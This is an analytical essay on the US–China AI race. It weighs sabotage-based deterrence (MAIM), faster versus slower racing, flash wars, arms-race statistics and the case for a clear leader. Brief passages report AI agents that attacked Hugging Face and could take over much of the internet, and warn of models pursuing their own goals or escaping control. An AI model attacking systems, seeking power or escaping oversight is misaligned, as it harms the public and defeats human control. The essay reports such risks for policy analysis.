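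The threat is also weaker because governments regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something "ostensibly harmless". They think either would be much more likely to take the risk if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely but could make those policymakers careless about losing control of AI.

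Hendrycks and Khoja expect officials to take AI more seriously as they come to understand it. They argue that almost anyone in 1930 would have found mutual assured destruction absurd. They also reject the RAND researchers' description of threatened sabotage as "unilateral and coercive", because they see the state seeking total dominance as the aggressor and the saboteur as acting in self-defence. Even if they are right, the state under attack will decide how to respond, and an American president is unlikely to accept that China burned down American data centres in self-defence.

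A state can still make a believable threat without promising to start a nuclear war. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, recalls Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. A threat to burn them both would not be convincing, but either can make an accidental fire more likely. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Sabotage could work the same way, since even a limited attack might lead to a war neither side wanted, but the threat is effective only to the extent that this danger is real.

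Better computer security could remove the safer forms of sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI companies using many AIs to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, a rival could threaten only missile strikes. Delaney therefore suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American dash should not want laboratories to reach the highest level of security. The US government seems unlikely to accept this advice, since a laboratory open to Chinese sabotage is also open to Chinese theft. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, calls theft a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

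Delaney's estimates imply a 42 per cent chance that China would carry out effective attacks, and Delaney puts the chance that the United States would then back down at 60 per cent. Together, these figures imply that MAIM has about a 25 per cent chance of slowing AI by at least six months. They also imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. Not every refusal would lead to war, but failing after two in five effective attacks is a poor result for a deterrent between nuclear powers. The estimates may also understate the chance that deterrence succeeds, since they give little weight to the possibility that the threat is so convincing that China never has to carry it out.

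### Signs of MAIM so far

American officials have played up their country's AI ambitions, although the leading state would have reason to play them down if MAIM already described how governments behave. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, contrasts the officials' statements with the warning in *Superintelligence Strategy*. An executive order of November 2025 describes a race for global technological dominance and compares the task with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. When the heads of leading AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, Vice President JD Vance described companies' requests for regulation as a Trojan horse.

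Fear of Chinese sabotage has had little visible effect on American policy, though public statements are an imperfect guide to private fears, and superintelligence may still seem too distant for the threat to matter. The American debate has, however, come to include sabotage by one side. The CNAS report of August 2026 considered how Washington might keep China from reaching AGI, which is different from a mutual arrangement in which the United States would accept the same limits.

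Games give some support to the prediction that states would resort to force. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a role-playing game in which teams represent governments and AI companies. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to keep the leader from deploying a transformative AI, and the game's developers say this concern has grown over time. Players don't have to live with the results of a war, so they may be more willing to start one than real leaders are. The countries in Root's game-theory model also end up sabotaging each other. This behaviour fits the claim that rivals will want to sabotage each other's AI, but deterrence has failed if they carry out the sabotage.

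### Fewer catastrophes, or earlier ones?

MAIM is meant to stop a leader from dominating everyone else and any state from rushing to build an AI it cannot control. But it also makes an attack on an AI programme more acceptable and means the attack would come sooner. Delaney compares three outcomes: a nuclear war that begins with sabotage, a negotiated slowdown, and an American dash that China does nothing to stop.

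Suppose that nuclear war and loss of control are both worth 0, and that a future in which humans control superintelligence is worth 1, whichever country leads. If a slowdown would raise the chance of keeping control from 60 to 80 per cent, threatening sabotage is worthwhile as long as the risk of it causing nuclear war is below 25 per cent. If the slowdown would raise the chance only from 90 to 95 per cent, the acceptable risk falls to about 5 per cent. Both figures assume the threat always produces a slowdown unless it leads to war, an assumption that favours MAIM.

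These figures also leave out any risk of war from a race without MAIM, which is unfair to MAIM. If the race alone carried a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war, the acceptable risks under MAIM would rise to about 33 and 15 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja's main reply to their critics is that superintelligence would lead to conflict anyway, and that clear warnings and gradual steps would make the conflict less violent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that both racing and deterrence could lead to nuclear war, and say they cannot tell which is more dangerous.

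They are also unsure whether deterrence would make AI safer. It would give researchers more time to learn how to control AI. But governments would want AI systems that could watch, outwit and obstruct a powerful enemy, and building them might encourage the power-seeking that makes AI hard to control.

An early clash can be less dangerous than a late one. While both countries still have working nuclear deterrents and neither expects defeat within weeks, they have strong reasons to keep a quarrel over a corrupted training run from spreading. A late clash would be more desperate. But the evidence that a project is dangerous is weakest early on, so early action would hit more projects that pose no threat. The case for MAIM is therefore strongest for covert sabotage, which governments already practise and tolerate to some extent. Missile strikes would be the least credible threat and the most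 dangerous to carry out.

The worst problem may be that the ability to sabotage could be temporary. If China saw the United States building data centres underground, or learning to train models across many small sites, it would know that its threat would soon lose its force. Like any declining state, it would then have a motive to attack while it still could. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid heavy fortification partly for this reason, and would treat it as a sign of hostile intent. Other strategists recommend more protection. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. Once the industry is resilient, an attack may no longer be worth attempting.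 The dangerous period is while a state is still building its defences, because a rival can't easily tell whether they are meant to protect the project from attack or to hide a dash for superintelligence.

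## Whether a faster, more visible race lowers the risk of miscalculation

Most writers on the AI race think that going faster makes war more likely. Sarah Kreps argues that it could do the opposite. In *Racing Toward Clarity*, her essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the main danger comes from the long period in which everyone knows that powerful AI is on its way but nobody knows how close anyone else is. Her argument runs roughly like this:

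1. Most crises escalate because governments misread each other's abilities, intentions and limits. Uncertainty causes more of these mistakes than the power of any weapon does.
2. Uncertainty about AI is greatest before AGI arrives, when states can't tell what rival systems can do or what a rival would fight over.
3. Faster development would shorten this period, and governments that could see enough of each other's progress would come to expect similar things.
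4. A faster and more visible race would therefore make war less likely.

The argument covers only war by miscalculation. A state may also attack because it correctly expects to fall far behind, and better information could make that attack more likely. For example, a government that saw a 10 per cent chance of a decisive American lead might hold back, then attack when good evidence raised its estimate to 60 per cent. Kreps would say that uncertainty feeds this fear too, because states assume the worst about what they cannot see. That is a good reason to let a rival see more if its fears are exaggerated, but not if they are accurate.

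### Using AGI to forecast a crisis

Kreps also expects AGI itself to help prevent miscalculation. She describes it as "cognitive infrastructure", a general tool for prediction and planning that governments could use before they act. A government considering a blockade could ask AGI how the blockade would affect politics inside the rival country, or whether a clash between the two countries' allies would spread.

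Kreps imagines governments and companies building their own systems and agreeing on common methods of testing them, without giving up their code. She thinks a single system under United Nations control is implausible. If rivals' systems produced similar forecasts, diplomats would have a shared starting point. Kreps thinks uniformity would be a virtue in a military crisis, even though people complain that AI makes writing and art more uniform.

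In the same volume, James Fearon doubts that even AGI could make precise predictions about events as complex as wars. The most important information is also secret. Only a few people know how much their government would risk over Taiwan, and they may gain by exaggerating it. Rivals would probably leave such facts out of a shared simulation, or put in false ones. Forecasts would be more useful on matters that neither side needs to hide, such as the effect of sanctions on food prices.

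Kreps accepts that AI systems could repeat flawed assumptions or make errors that build up over a chain of reasoning. If an analysis has ten steps and each is 98 per cent reliable, the whole has only an 82 per cent chance of being right. She wants armed forces to start testing these systems early and to prepare for known faults, much as they do with aircraft, but such testing takes time. Rival governments using similar systems could also be misled by the same mistake. They would both be too careful if their systems overestimated the danger of a confrontation, but could start a war that neither expected if the systems underestimated it.

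Governments may not need to hurry towards AGI to get this kind of help. Kreps herself expects large models that can run simulations to arrive before full AGI.

### Kreps's assumptions in 2026

In 2025, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, or between 2040 and 2055. In the same volume, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. He made no forecast about robots.

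Progress in 2026 looks more like Brundage's forecast. If the present rate continues, the best public models' time horizon on METR's tasks will grow from 27 hours to about 330 hours, or roughly two months of full-time work, by the end of 2027. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, so Brundage's forecast may be too early, but a wait of at least 15 years now looks long.

How much a faster race could shorten the period of uncertainty depends on how far away AGI is. Racing might remove ten years of uncertainty if AGI were 20 years away, but only some months if it is two or three years away, and governments would lose those months of preparation. Kreps could reply that a short wait is what she wanted, but in that case the uncertain period would end soon without a race.

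She also assumes moderate transparency. Governments and leading companies could see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, while code and training data stayed private. She suggests tracking chips and energy use, and she welcomes the Trump administration's support for open models, which outsiders can examine.

This assumption holds fairly well for released models, which government testers can examine, although estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag ranged from two to eight months. Unreleased models are much harder to judge. For example, outsiders can check little of what METR found inside Anthropic. They therefore know least about whether AI is speeding up AI research, which could matter most to a frightened rival.

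Racing also gives states reasons to hide their progress. Kreps calls this a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that opens up alone may help a rival that stays closed. She suggests that China might prefer secrecy, but the United States has also restricted access, for example by banning non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5. Denying Chinese users the best American models may protect the American lead, but it leaves Beijing with less information about what those models can do.

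If competitive pressure does make rivals less open, Kreps's two recommendations conflict, since going faster would make the race less visible.

### Brundage's case against speed

In *Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster*, Brundage uses the Cold War to argue for more time. In Brundage's account, the superpowers became fairly stable only after years of developing ideas such as mutual assured destruction, holding talks between their armed forces and finding ways to build confidence. They set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis showed how badly they needed one, and arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation. AI could change the military balance within weeks or months, so governments might face a new danger before they agreed how to handle the last one.

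One of the crises he fears is a flash war between automated systems. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped cause a plunge in American share prices, most of which recovered within the hour. A military version might begin when one side's software mistakes a patrol for an attack and jams the patrol's communications. The other side's software might treat the jamming as the start of an assault and open fire, which would seem to confirm the first system's mistake. A missile strike can't be reversed the way stock exchanges cancelled some of the flash crash trades.

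Even if humans are still formally in charge, Brundage worries that officers may rely too heavily on an AI's recommendations because they have no time to check them. He adds that AI systems may not be deterred the way people are, so a threat that would make a general hesitate might have no effect on the software.

The risk of a flash war depends on how fast military systems react and how much authority they have, so even a slow race could produce one. Racing adds to the danger. Brundage expects armed forces to see caution as too great a disadvantage if their rivals automate first, and a fast race leaves less time for testing. The hardest thing to test is how a country's systems will interact with an enemy's, because neither side has the other's software.

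Rivals can take some precautions quickly. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. These steps might stop a flash war from becoming nuclear, but officials could not use the channel to stop a battle that lasted seconds. Stopping one would require limits in the systems themselves, like the automatic pauses that stock exchanges use when prices fall sharply.

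Brundage also expects speed to make what he calls preemptive war more likely. A government that believed a rival was weeks away from an AI that could disable the government's nuclear deterrent might attack without waiting for better evidence. Kreps and Brundage agree that acting on poor information is dangerous, but Brundage thinks speed leaves governments less time to improve it. Fearon agrees that shorter timelines could plausibly cause panicked responses.

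Some simple arithmetic shows what divides them. Suppose the uncertain period would last 20 years, with a 1 per cent risk of war each year. The total risk is about 18 per cent. The table shows what happens if racing cuts the period to ten years:

| Effect of racing on the yearly risk | Yearly risk | Total risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% |
| Doubles it | 2% | 18% |
| Triples it | 3% | 26% |

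Halving the length of the period lowers the total risk of miscalculation only if the yearly risk less than doubles. Neither Kreps nor Brundage estimates how much it would rise.

### What ended the crises of the early Cold War?

Kreps argues that from 1945 to 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union knew too little about each other, and that this led to repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

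But the atomic bomb already existed throughout this period. The Americans used it in 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Cohen (2015), in *Fear and Learning in Tehran*, dates the most dangerous years of the Cold War from 1959, when Soviet missiles could reliably hit the United States. If AGI follows the same pattern, its arrival could begin the most dangerous period instead of ending it. Kreps can answer that AGI, unlike the bomb, might help people forecast a crisis, so her case depends heavily on that claim.

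Better information did not end Cold War crises. By late 1961 the American government knew from satellite photographs that it had far more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union, and said so publicly. The Cuban missile crisis came a year later. Some historians think this exposure of Soviet weakness encouraged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to put missiles in Cuba.

Cohen argues that fear made Khrushchev give up his belief that nuclear threats would get him what he wanted in Berlin and elsewhere, and that this happened only after he thought nuclear war was imminent. Khrushchev told his colleagues, "We started out and then got afraid." Although the balance of power had hardly changed, he did not try to put missiles back in Cuba, accepted the situation in West Berlin and offered concessions in talks on banning nuclear tests.

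Cohen finds the same pattern in two other countries:

- **China** tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and fought Soviet troops on a disputed border island in 1969. Mao Zedong then feared a nuclear attack and had China's leaders leave Beijing. China has not used force against Soviet or Russian positions since.
- **Pakistan** had nuclear weapons by about 1990 and increased its support for the insurgency in Kashmir, where yearly deaths rose from 30 in 1988 to more than 4,500 in 2001. After a war scare with India in 2002, the violence declined, and by 2012 deaths were almost back to their earlier level.

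By Cohen's dates, the lesson took about three years to learn in the Soviet case, five in China's and 12 in Pakistan's. Horowitz (2009) finds statistical support in a wider set of disputes. States that have recently acquired nuclear weapons are more likely to respond in kind to military challenges, and their opponents are more likely to respond in kind to theirs. The effect reverses over time.

Three cases are not many, and historians can't measure fear precisely. The lesson also did not last everywhere, since India and Pakistan exchanged air strikes in 2019 and fought for four days in 2025. And the crises can be described as learning experiences only because none of them ended in nuclear war.

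Still, this history fits poorly with the idea that a faster race is safer. Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, agrees with Kreps that uncertainty is dangerous, and thinks war is most likely at the start of an arms race, when uncertainty is greatest. But in Huntington's account, continuing the race reduces the danger, because each side learns to expect the other's regular increases.

If the yearly risk of war halved every five years as rivals got used to each other, about 80 per cent of the danger in a 20-year period would fall in the first ten. Shortening the period to ten years would remove only a fifth of the danger, so even a small increase in the early risk could outweigh the benefit.

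Huntington lists 13 races between 1840 and the 1950s. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, the editor calculated that the five races that ended in war had lasted about five years on average, the three that ended with some form of arms control about ten, and the five that petered out about 20. (These groups add up to 13, but only 12 of the races had ended when the essay first appeared, so the averages are rough.) The figures are only weak evidence that slow races are safer, because a war ends an arms race, so races that lead to war will tend to be short, and because all five wars on the list were parts of the two world wars.

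One of Huntington's cases supports Kreps. France and Britain competed for 25 years to build better warships, and new technology repeatedly changed who was ahead. In May 1861 France had 15 ironclads, or armoured ships, built or under construction, and Britain had seven. The British had learned of the French plans in February and responded with a programme of nine more. By 1866 Britain led 19 to 13, and the two countries had not gone to war. Technology was changing quickly, and Britain could see enough to respond. But warships took years to build, so a government that noticed its rival's plans had time to react.

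Leaders might also learn faster in a faster AI race, if they learn from events rather than from the passing of time. The leaders Cohen describes did learn from events, but those events were near-disasters. Cohen also cites psychology experiments showing that fear makes people more cautious when they believe they have some control over what frightens them, but has little effect when they believe they have none. So leaders who had watched automated systems fight a battle without them might not draw the lesson that Khrushchev did.

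### What the statistics show about arms races

Kreps's argument would be stronger if past arms races had made rivals less likely to fight. Political scientists have tested this since the 1970s, mostly by checking whether disputes in which states threatened or used force were more likely to become wars if an arms race came first.

In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) found that 23 of 28 disputes between major powers became wars when they followed an arms race, compared with three of 71 when they did not. Wallace identified arms races by multiplying the rates at which the two sides had been increasing their military spending, so the result was high only if both were arming quickly.

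Critics objected that Wallace had counted the world wars many times over, as separate disputes between pairs of countries. They also could not reproduce the index, and they suspected that it picked up cases in which only one side was arming. Later counts found a much smaller difference:

| Disputes counted | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, major powers | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
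| Critics' recount, major powers | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, disputes involving major powers | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Newer data, strategic rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

The difference in the critics' recount is small enough to be chance. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tested several measures of arms races on several sets of disputes, and found a positive link between arms races and escalation every time. Removing the contested cases from the world wars made little difference. Many of the races that both Wallace and the critics had counted as peaceful were between countries that went to war within five years. The newer data use a provisional measure of arms races, but the rates are close to Sample's.

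In Sample's data, only about a quarter of disputes that followed an arms race became wars, though that is about three times the rate for other disputes. More than half of the wars in the data happened without an arms race. *Arms Race Instability and War* (Smith 1980) similarly found that arms races preceded only half of the wars between states on a standard list.

These comparisons start with disputes, so they leave out any disputes that an arms race deters. Suppose that 100 pairs of rivals race, and that ten of them have a dispute and three go to war. Another 100 pairs do not race, and 50 of them have a dispute and four go to war. Disputes become wars 30 per cent of the time among the racers and only 8 per cent among the others, although the racers have fewer wars.

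In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) looked for arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not the rivals had a dispute, and then checked whether disputes or wars followed. Arms races made both more likely. This is the best evidence against the idea that racing deters conflict.

Showing that the races caused the wars is harder. States arm because they expect trouble, so hostility could produce both the race and the war. Gibler and colleagues tried to account for this with a model that separates the causes of disputes from the causes of war, and they still found no deterrent effect. But no statistical model can fully measure how much two governments hate or fear each other. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for research to establish whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious,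 a question that remains open.

Kreps could also object that these studies are about military spending, not AI, and that none of them compares fast and slow races between equally hostile rivals. Wallace's index comes closest to measuring speed, but it's the least reliable. Smith's work suggests that a race's pattern matters too. In a stable race, each side's response is smaller than the increase that provoked it, so an increase of 100 might lead to one of 80, then 64, until spending levels off. If an increase of 100 leads to one of 120, then 144, the race is unstable, which Smith argues is a warning of war. A race can be fast without being unstable. Nobody has shown whether the AI race is stable, and competition between companies within each country makes it hard to tell how much either state is responding to the other.

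The statistics therefore don't prove that racing causes war, but they don't support the hope that it prevents war either. They provide much less evidence about the effect of visibility. Many of these races involved armies and battleships that rivals could count, and Huntington notes that the state starting a race usually announces its plans. Seeing the build-up was evidently not enough to keep the peace in 1914.

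### Visibility without speed

The part of Kreps's argument about visibility has better support. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) uses a mathematical model of two states, one of which can invest in a large and rapid increase in its power. If its rival can see perfectly whether it invests, the two states stay at peace. The first state doesn't invest because it knows that would provoke an attack, and the rival sees this and has no reason to attack.

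If a state could hide its investment and expected its rival to wait for proof, it would be tempted to invest in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence, and its target may turn out to have been harmless.

An invented example shows how imperfect visibility could help. Suppose a government would lose 10 by attacking and 50 if its rival achieved a secret breakthrough, so it attacks if it thinks the chance of a secret project is above 20 per cent. It starts with an estimate of 30 per cent. Its spies then look for a project and find nothing:

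| Chance that spies would detect a real project | Estimate after they find nothing | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | Attack |
| 40% | 20.5% | Attack, just |
| 60% | 14.6% | Wait |

Spies who would detect 60 per cent of projects can still prevent a mistaken attack. This supports Kreps's view that rivals could gain from moderate transparency without opening up completely. However, a fast race could reverse the gain. If projects moved so quickly that the spies' chance of detecting one fell to 40 per cent, the government would attack after all.

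This reasoning does not require AGI to arrive sooner. Governments could show each other more at any pace of development, and a slower pace would give analysts longer to interpret what they saw. Kreps treats speed and visibility as parts of the same solution, but theory supports only visibility, and history gives little reason to think that speed would help.

Visibility also has drawbacks. In the model of Debs and Monteiro, it keeps the peace only because the rival would attack if it saw a build-up, so visibility would need to be backed by a similarly believable threat to work the same way in an AI race. Seeing that a rival is close can also tempt developers to cut safety precautions. A government may also learn that its fears were justified. Openness is most likely to reassure a rival when the leading state really is holding back.

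## Whether two close rivals are safer than one clear leader

If neither the United States nor China can get far ahead in AI, neither can disarm or dominate the other. This argument applies the old idea of a balance of power, that states are safer when none is much stronger than the rest. A state that is level with its rival does not expect a sudden fall in power, so it lacks the main motive for a preventive attack. It also still has a chance of winning the race, which a war would put at risk.

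Katzke and Futerman oppose racing but concede a version of this argument. They think the United States could try to build superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its nuclear-armed rivals did not understand what superintelligence could do, did not know how close the project was to succeeding, or thought they had a good enough chance of winning themselves. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to China, losing is worth 0, and attacking American data centres is worth 3 overall. China would attack if it put its chance of winning below 30 per cent, so at 45 per cent it would keep racing.

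Spying can have a similar effect, because China can keep up if it can steal American research and has more reason to attack if it can't. Katzke and Futerman treat this as a dilemma for the United States, since good security would protect its lead but make war more likely. They don't recommend a close race as a solution, because both countries would put nearly everything into speed and have no time left for safety.

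The parity argument also depends on what happens at the end of the race. If the winner takes everything, two equal rivals each have a 50 per cent chance of total defeat. In the example above, racing at parity is worth 5, so a state that could get 6 by attacking would attack even though neither side was ahead. Parity is much more reassuring if both sides expect it to last, which requires that AI research not speed up so sharply that a lead of a few weeks becomes decisive.

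Getting to parity may be dangerous too. A leader might strike just before its rival catches up, if Burdette and Demelash are right about states that are about to lose a monopoly on AGI.

### Intriligator and Brito's missile model

During the Cold War, the economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito expressed mathematically the idea that build-ups can bring peace. In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (1984), they concluded that an arms race between two nuclear powers could lead to war or to peace, depending on how many weapons each side had at the start and at the end. Disarmament could also lead to either.

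They built on a model of a missile war that Brito and Intriligator (1974) also used in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*. Each country can fire at the other's missiles or at its cities. One number is how many enemy missiles each missile destroys, and another is how many casualties it causes when fired at a city. A country that uses both strategies does best by firing at missiles first and switching to cities later.

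A simplified version shows how the regions arise. Suppose the attacker fires all its missiles at the defender's missiles, and the defender then fires whatever survives at the attacker's cities. If f is the number of missiles that each attacking missile destroys on average, then

surviving missiles = defender's missiles − f × attacker's missiles

Let f be 0.5. Retaliation by 100 or more missiles is unacceptable to either government and deters it from attacking. Either government would accept retaliation by 20 or fewer. Between 20 and 100, a government is neither deterred from attacking nor inclined to attack.

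| A's missiles | B's missiles | A's survivors if B attacks | B's survivors if A attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 | Either could attack at an acceptable cost |
| 120 | 30 | 105 | 0 | A deters B, but B does not deter A |
| 300 | 300 | 150 | 150 | Each deters the other |
| 300 | 160 | 220 | 10 | B has disarmed alone and no longer deters A |
| 600 | 300 | 450 | 0 | A has built up alone and B no longer deters it |

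With 30 missiles each, both governments also have reason to launch first, because the one that waits may lose its missiles. If both build up to 300, they deter each other, but the danger returns if they later cut back to 30.

In a model of missile deterrence, two rivals need at least 200 missiles each to deter one another, and the gap between their arsenals can widen as both grow. A country with 300 missiles can deter a rival that has up to 400, and a country with 1,000 can deter one that has up to 1,800. Rivals therefore don't need equal arsenals, and having many more missiles than the minimum protects them against small changes in the balance.

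*The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* (Kugler and Zagare, 1990) reports that, on Intriligator and Brito's account, the superpowers reached the cone of mutual deterrence only around 1974. Before that they passed through periods in which neither could deter the other, or only the stronger could. The model has no good explanation for why there was no war in those periods, and Kugler and Zagare think its best one is luck. The United States may have held back because it was content with the world as it was, but that doesn't explain why the Soviet Union never struck China's small arsenal.

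Other political scientists doubted the model's optimistic conclusions. In *Arms Races and War Initiation* (1986), Thomas Mayer varied its assumptions and found that in most of the alternative versions, an arms race was unlikely to lead to a stable peace. In at least one, mutual deterrence might not be possible. He also found that war did not become more likely when both sides disarmed to a moderate level. Intriligator and Brito replied in *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model* (1986) that the results of a theoretical model depend entirely on its assumptions, which is also true of their own model.

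Kugler and Zagare reject the link between parity and peace altogether. They draw on power transition theory, which holds that major wars become possible when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state. Before then, the challenger is too weak to win, and the dominant state has no wish to change an order that suits it. About half of the recorded transitions between major powers led to a major war. This record is a reason not to hope that China will draw level, but the evidence comes largely from wars fought before nuclear weapons existed, and it concerns a country's overall power, of which AI is one part.

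### Why AI may lack an equivalent of secure retaliation

In the missile model, a country's safety depends on how many of its missiles would survive an attack. Equality alone does not keep the peace, since either of the two countries with 30 missiles each could attack.

AI has no obvious equivalent to a nuclear force that can survive an attack and retaliate. If the United States gained a decisive advantage, a Chinese AI that was almost as good could help China defend itself, but it would not automatically let China inflict unacceptable harm in return. An AI programme is also vulnerable to attack because it depends on large buildings that can't move. The threat of retaliation would still come mainly from nuclear weapons, so two close rivals in AI are safe from each other only while those weapons work.

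AI could weaken nuclear deterrence without changing the number of missiles on either side. If better sensors raised f from 0.5 to 0.8, two countries with 300 missiles each would have only 60 left after a first strike, and they would need 500 each to restore mutual deterrence. If f reached 1, equal arsenals of any size would leave no surviving missiles. Missile defence has a similar effect. With f at 0.5, a defence that stopped 80 per cent of the 150 surviving missiles would let only 30 through. An AI race is a race in the quality of weapons, which Intriligator and Brito found could make crises less stable.

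The parity argument is more convincing if equal AI is meant to protect nuclear deterrence, not replace it. When one country's AI designs better sensors, the other's can design better decoys, so f need not rise much. This doesn't require exact parity. If a disarming strike takes years to prepare, as Pimpale expects, a rival a few months behind would have time to respond, so a small gap may prevent domination nearly as well as parity would.

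The missile model also leaves out a kind of accident that AI can cause. Two countries that push each other towards more capable AI may both end up with systems they don't know how to control. A missile race doesn't have this effect, because a missile is no harder to control when both countries have doubled their arsenals.

### The case for a clear leader

Nick Bostrom described the trade-off in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). When AI developers share their science and code, their rivals can catch up, which makes it less likely that one group will monopolise the power of advanced AI. But a tighter race also leaves the leader less time to work on control, because any safety method that causes a delay may make it lose. A developer could stop for five months and still come first if it were six months ahead, but not if it were two weeks ahead. In Armstrong, Bostrom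 and Shulman's model, too, a leader takes more precautions when it knows that its rival is far behind.

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) made the best-known political case for a large lead. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the group of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face might take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. On this view, a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of the time.

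A lead is one source of the extra time. According to CBS News, Amodei wanted democracies to slow their own progress while keeping their lead as large as possible, to give them "breathing room". He saw a Chinese lead as a "grave danger" to the world, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In an earlier interview, he told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were neck and neck at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing the technology forward.

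Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that a close race might make governments reluctant to regulate. It also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. In a CAISI test that used a common trick to get around models' safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

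These figures are good evidence about misuse but weaker evidence about loss of control. A model that refuses to help criminals may still pursue its own goals. American models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, which Amodei treats as the main warning of that danger. If the most capable models are the most likely to escape, the leader needs to be more careful than its rival.

### When closing the gap raises the risk

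*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, suggests that whether a close race is safer depends partly on how hostile the rivals are. When they are only moderately hostile, the laggard leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up, so closing the gap raises the risk. A bitterly hostile laggard would probably be less willing to hold back, since it has little to gain from letting its rival win safely.

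*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leader and a laggard that can each race or pause. In the model, racing gives a state a speed advantage over a rival that pauses, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarises the four possible outcomes: both states pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader pauses while the laggard races.

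The example below uses invented numbers to show how the size of the lead could matter. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −2 to both states. A state that races alone multiplies its odds of winning by 4.5, which raises a 10 per cent chance to 33 per cent.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | What the states do | Chance of catastrophe |
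|---|---|---|
| 50% (parity) | Both pause if they trust each other, otherwise both race | 0% or 15% |
| 70% | Both race | 15% |
| 90% | The laggard races and the leader pauses | 5% |
| 99% | The laggard races and the leader pauses | 0.7% |

A small lead is the worst case here. At parity, each state has enough chance of a safe victory that neither wants to spoil it by racing first. When the leader's chance is 70 per cent, the laggard has less to lose and races whatever the leader does. Its racing would cut the leader's chance to 34 per cent, so the leader races too. When the leader's chance is 90 per cent, it can accept the risk of pausing while the laggard races, and the danger falls because the laggard seldom wins.

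*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives some support to the idea that laggards take more risks. Players in the experiment chose unsafe development more when they were behind. Safe development moved a player forward one step per round and unsafe development one and a half, so a player two steps behind a safe rival needed four unsafe rounds to catch up. However, only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was going to lose anyway risked nothing by being unsafe. In a real race, a country that lost control of its AI could suffer along with everyone else.

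The New Indian Express criticises Amodei for relying on export controls. It says the model predicts that a laggard will stop racing when it takes catastrophe more seriously, and that depriving it of chips won't have this effect. The example above partly supports this criticism. When the leader's chance is 90 per cent, the laggard would pause if a catastrophe were worth −4 to it instead of −2. Raising the leader's chance to 99 per cent would not make the laggard pause, but it would cut the chance of catastrophe from 5 per cent to less than 1. Export controls might therefore reduce the risk of an accident even if they didn't make China more cautious.

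Lowering the stakes would help more than changing the size of the lead. If losing safely were worth 0.5 instead of 0, neither state would start a race, however large or small the lead.

### China's reply

China's commerce ministry took Amodei's proposal as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony", not as a safety measure, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun complained to reporters of fearmongering, as KPBS reports. Stan observes that the commerce ministry treated a company executive's blog post as White House policy. In fact, President Trump rejected the call to slow down.

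Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, raised the more substantial objection. He pointed out that Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips and widen the American lead, yet accepts that slowing AI will eventually require China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic would gain commercially from the restrictions because it competes with Chinese open-source models.

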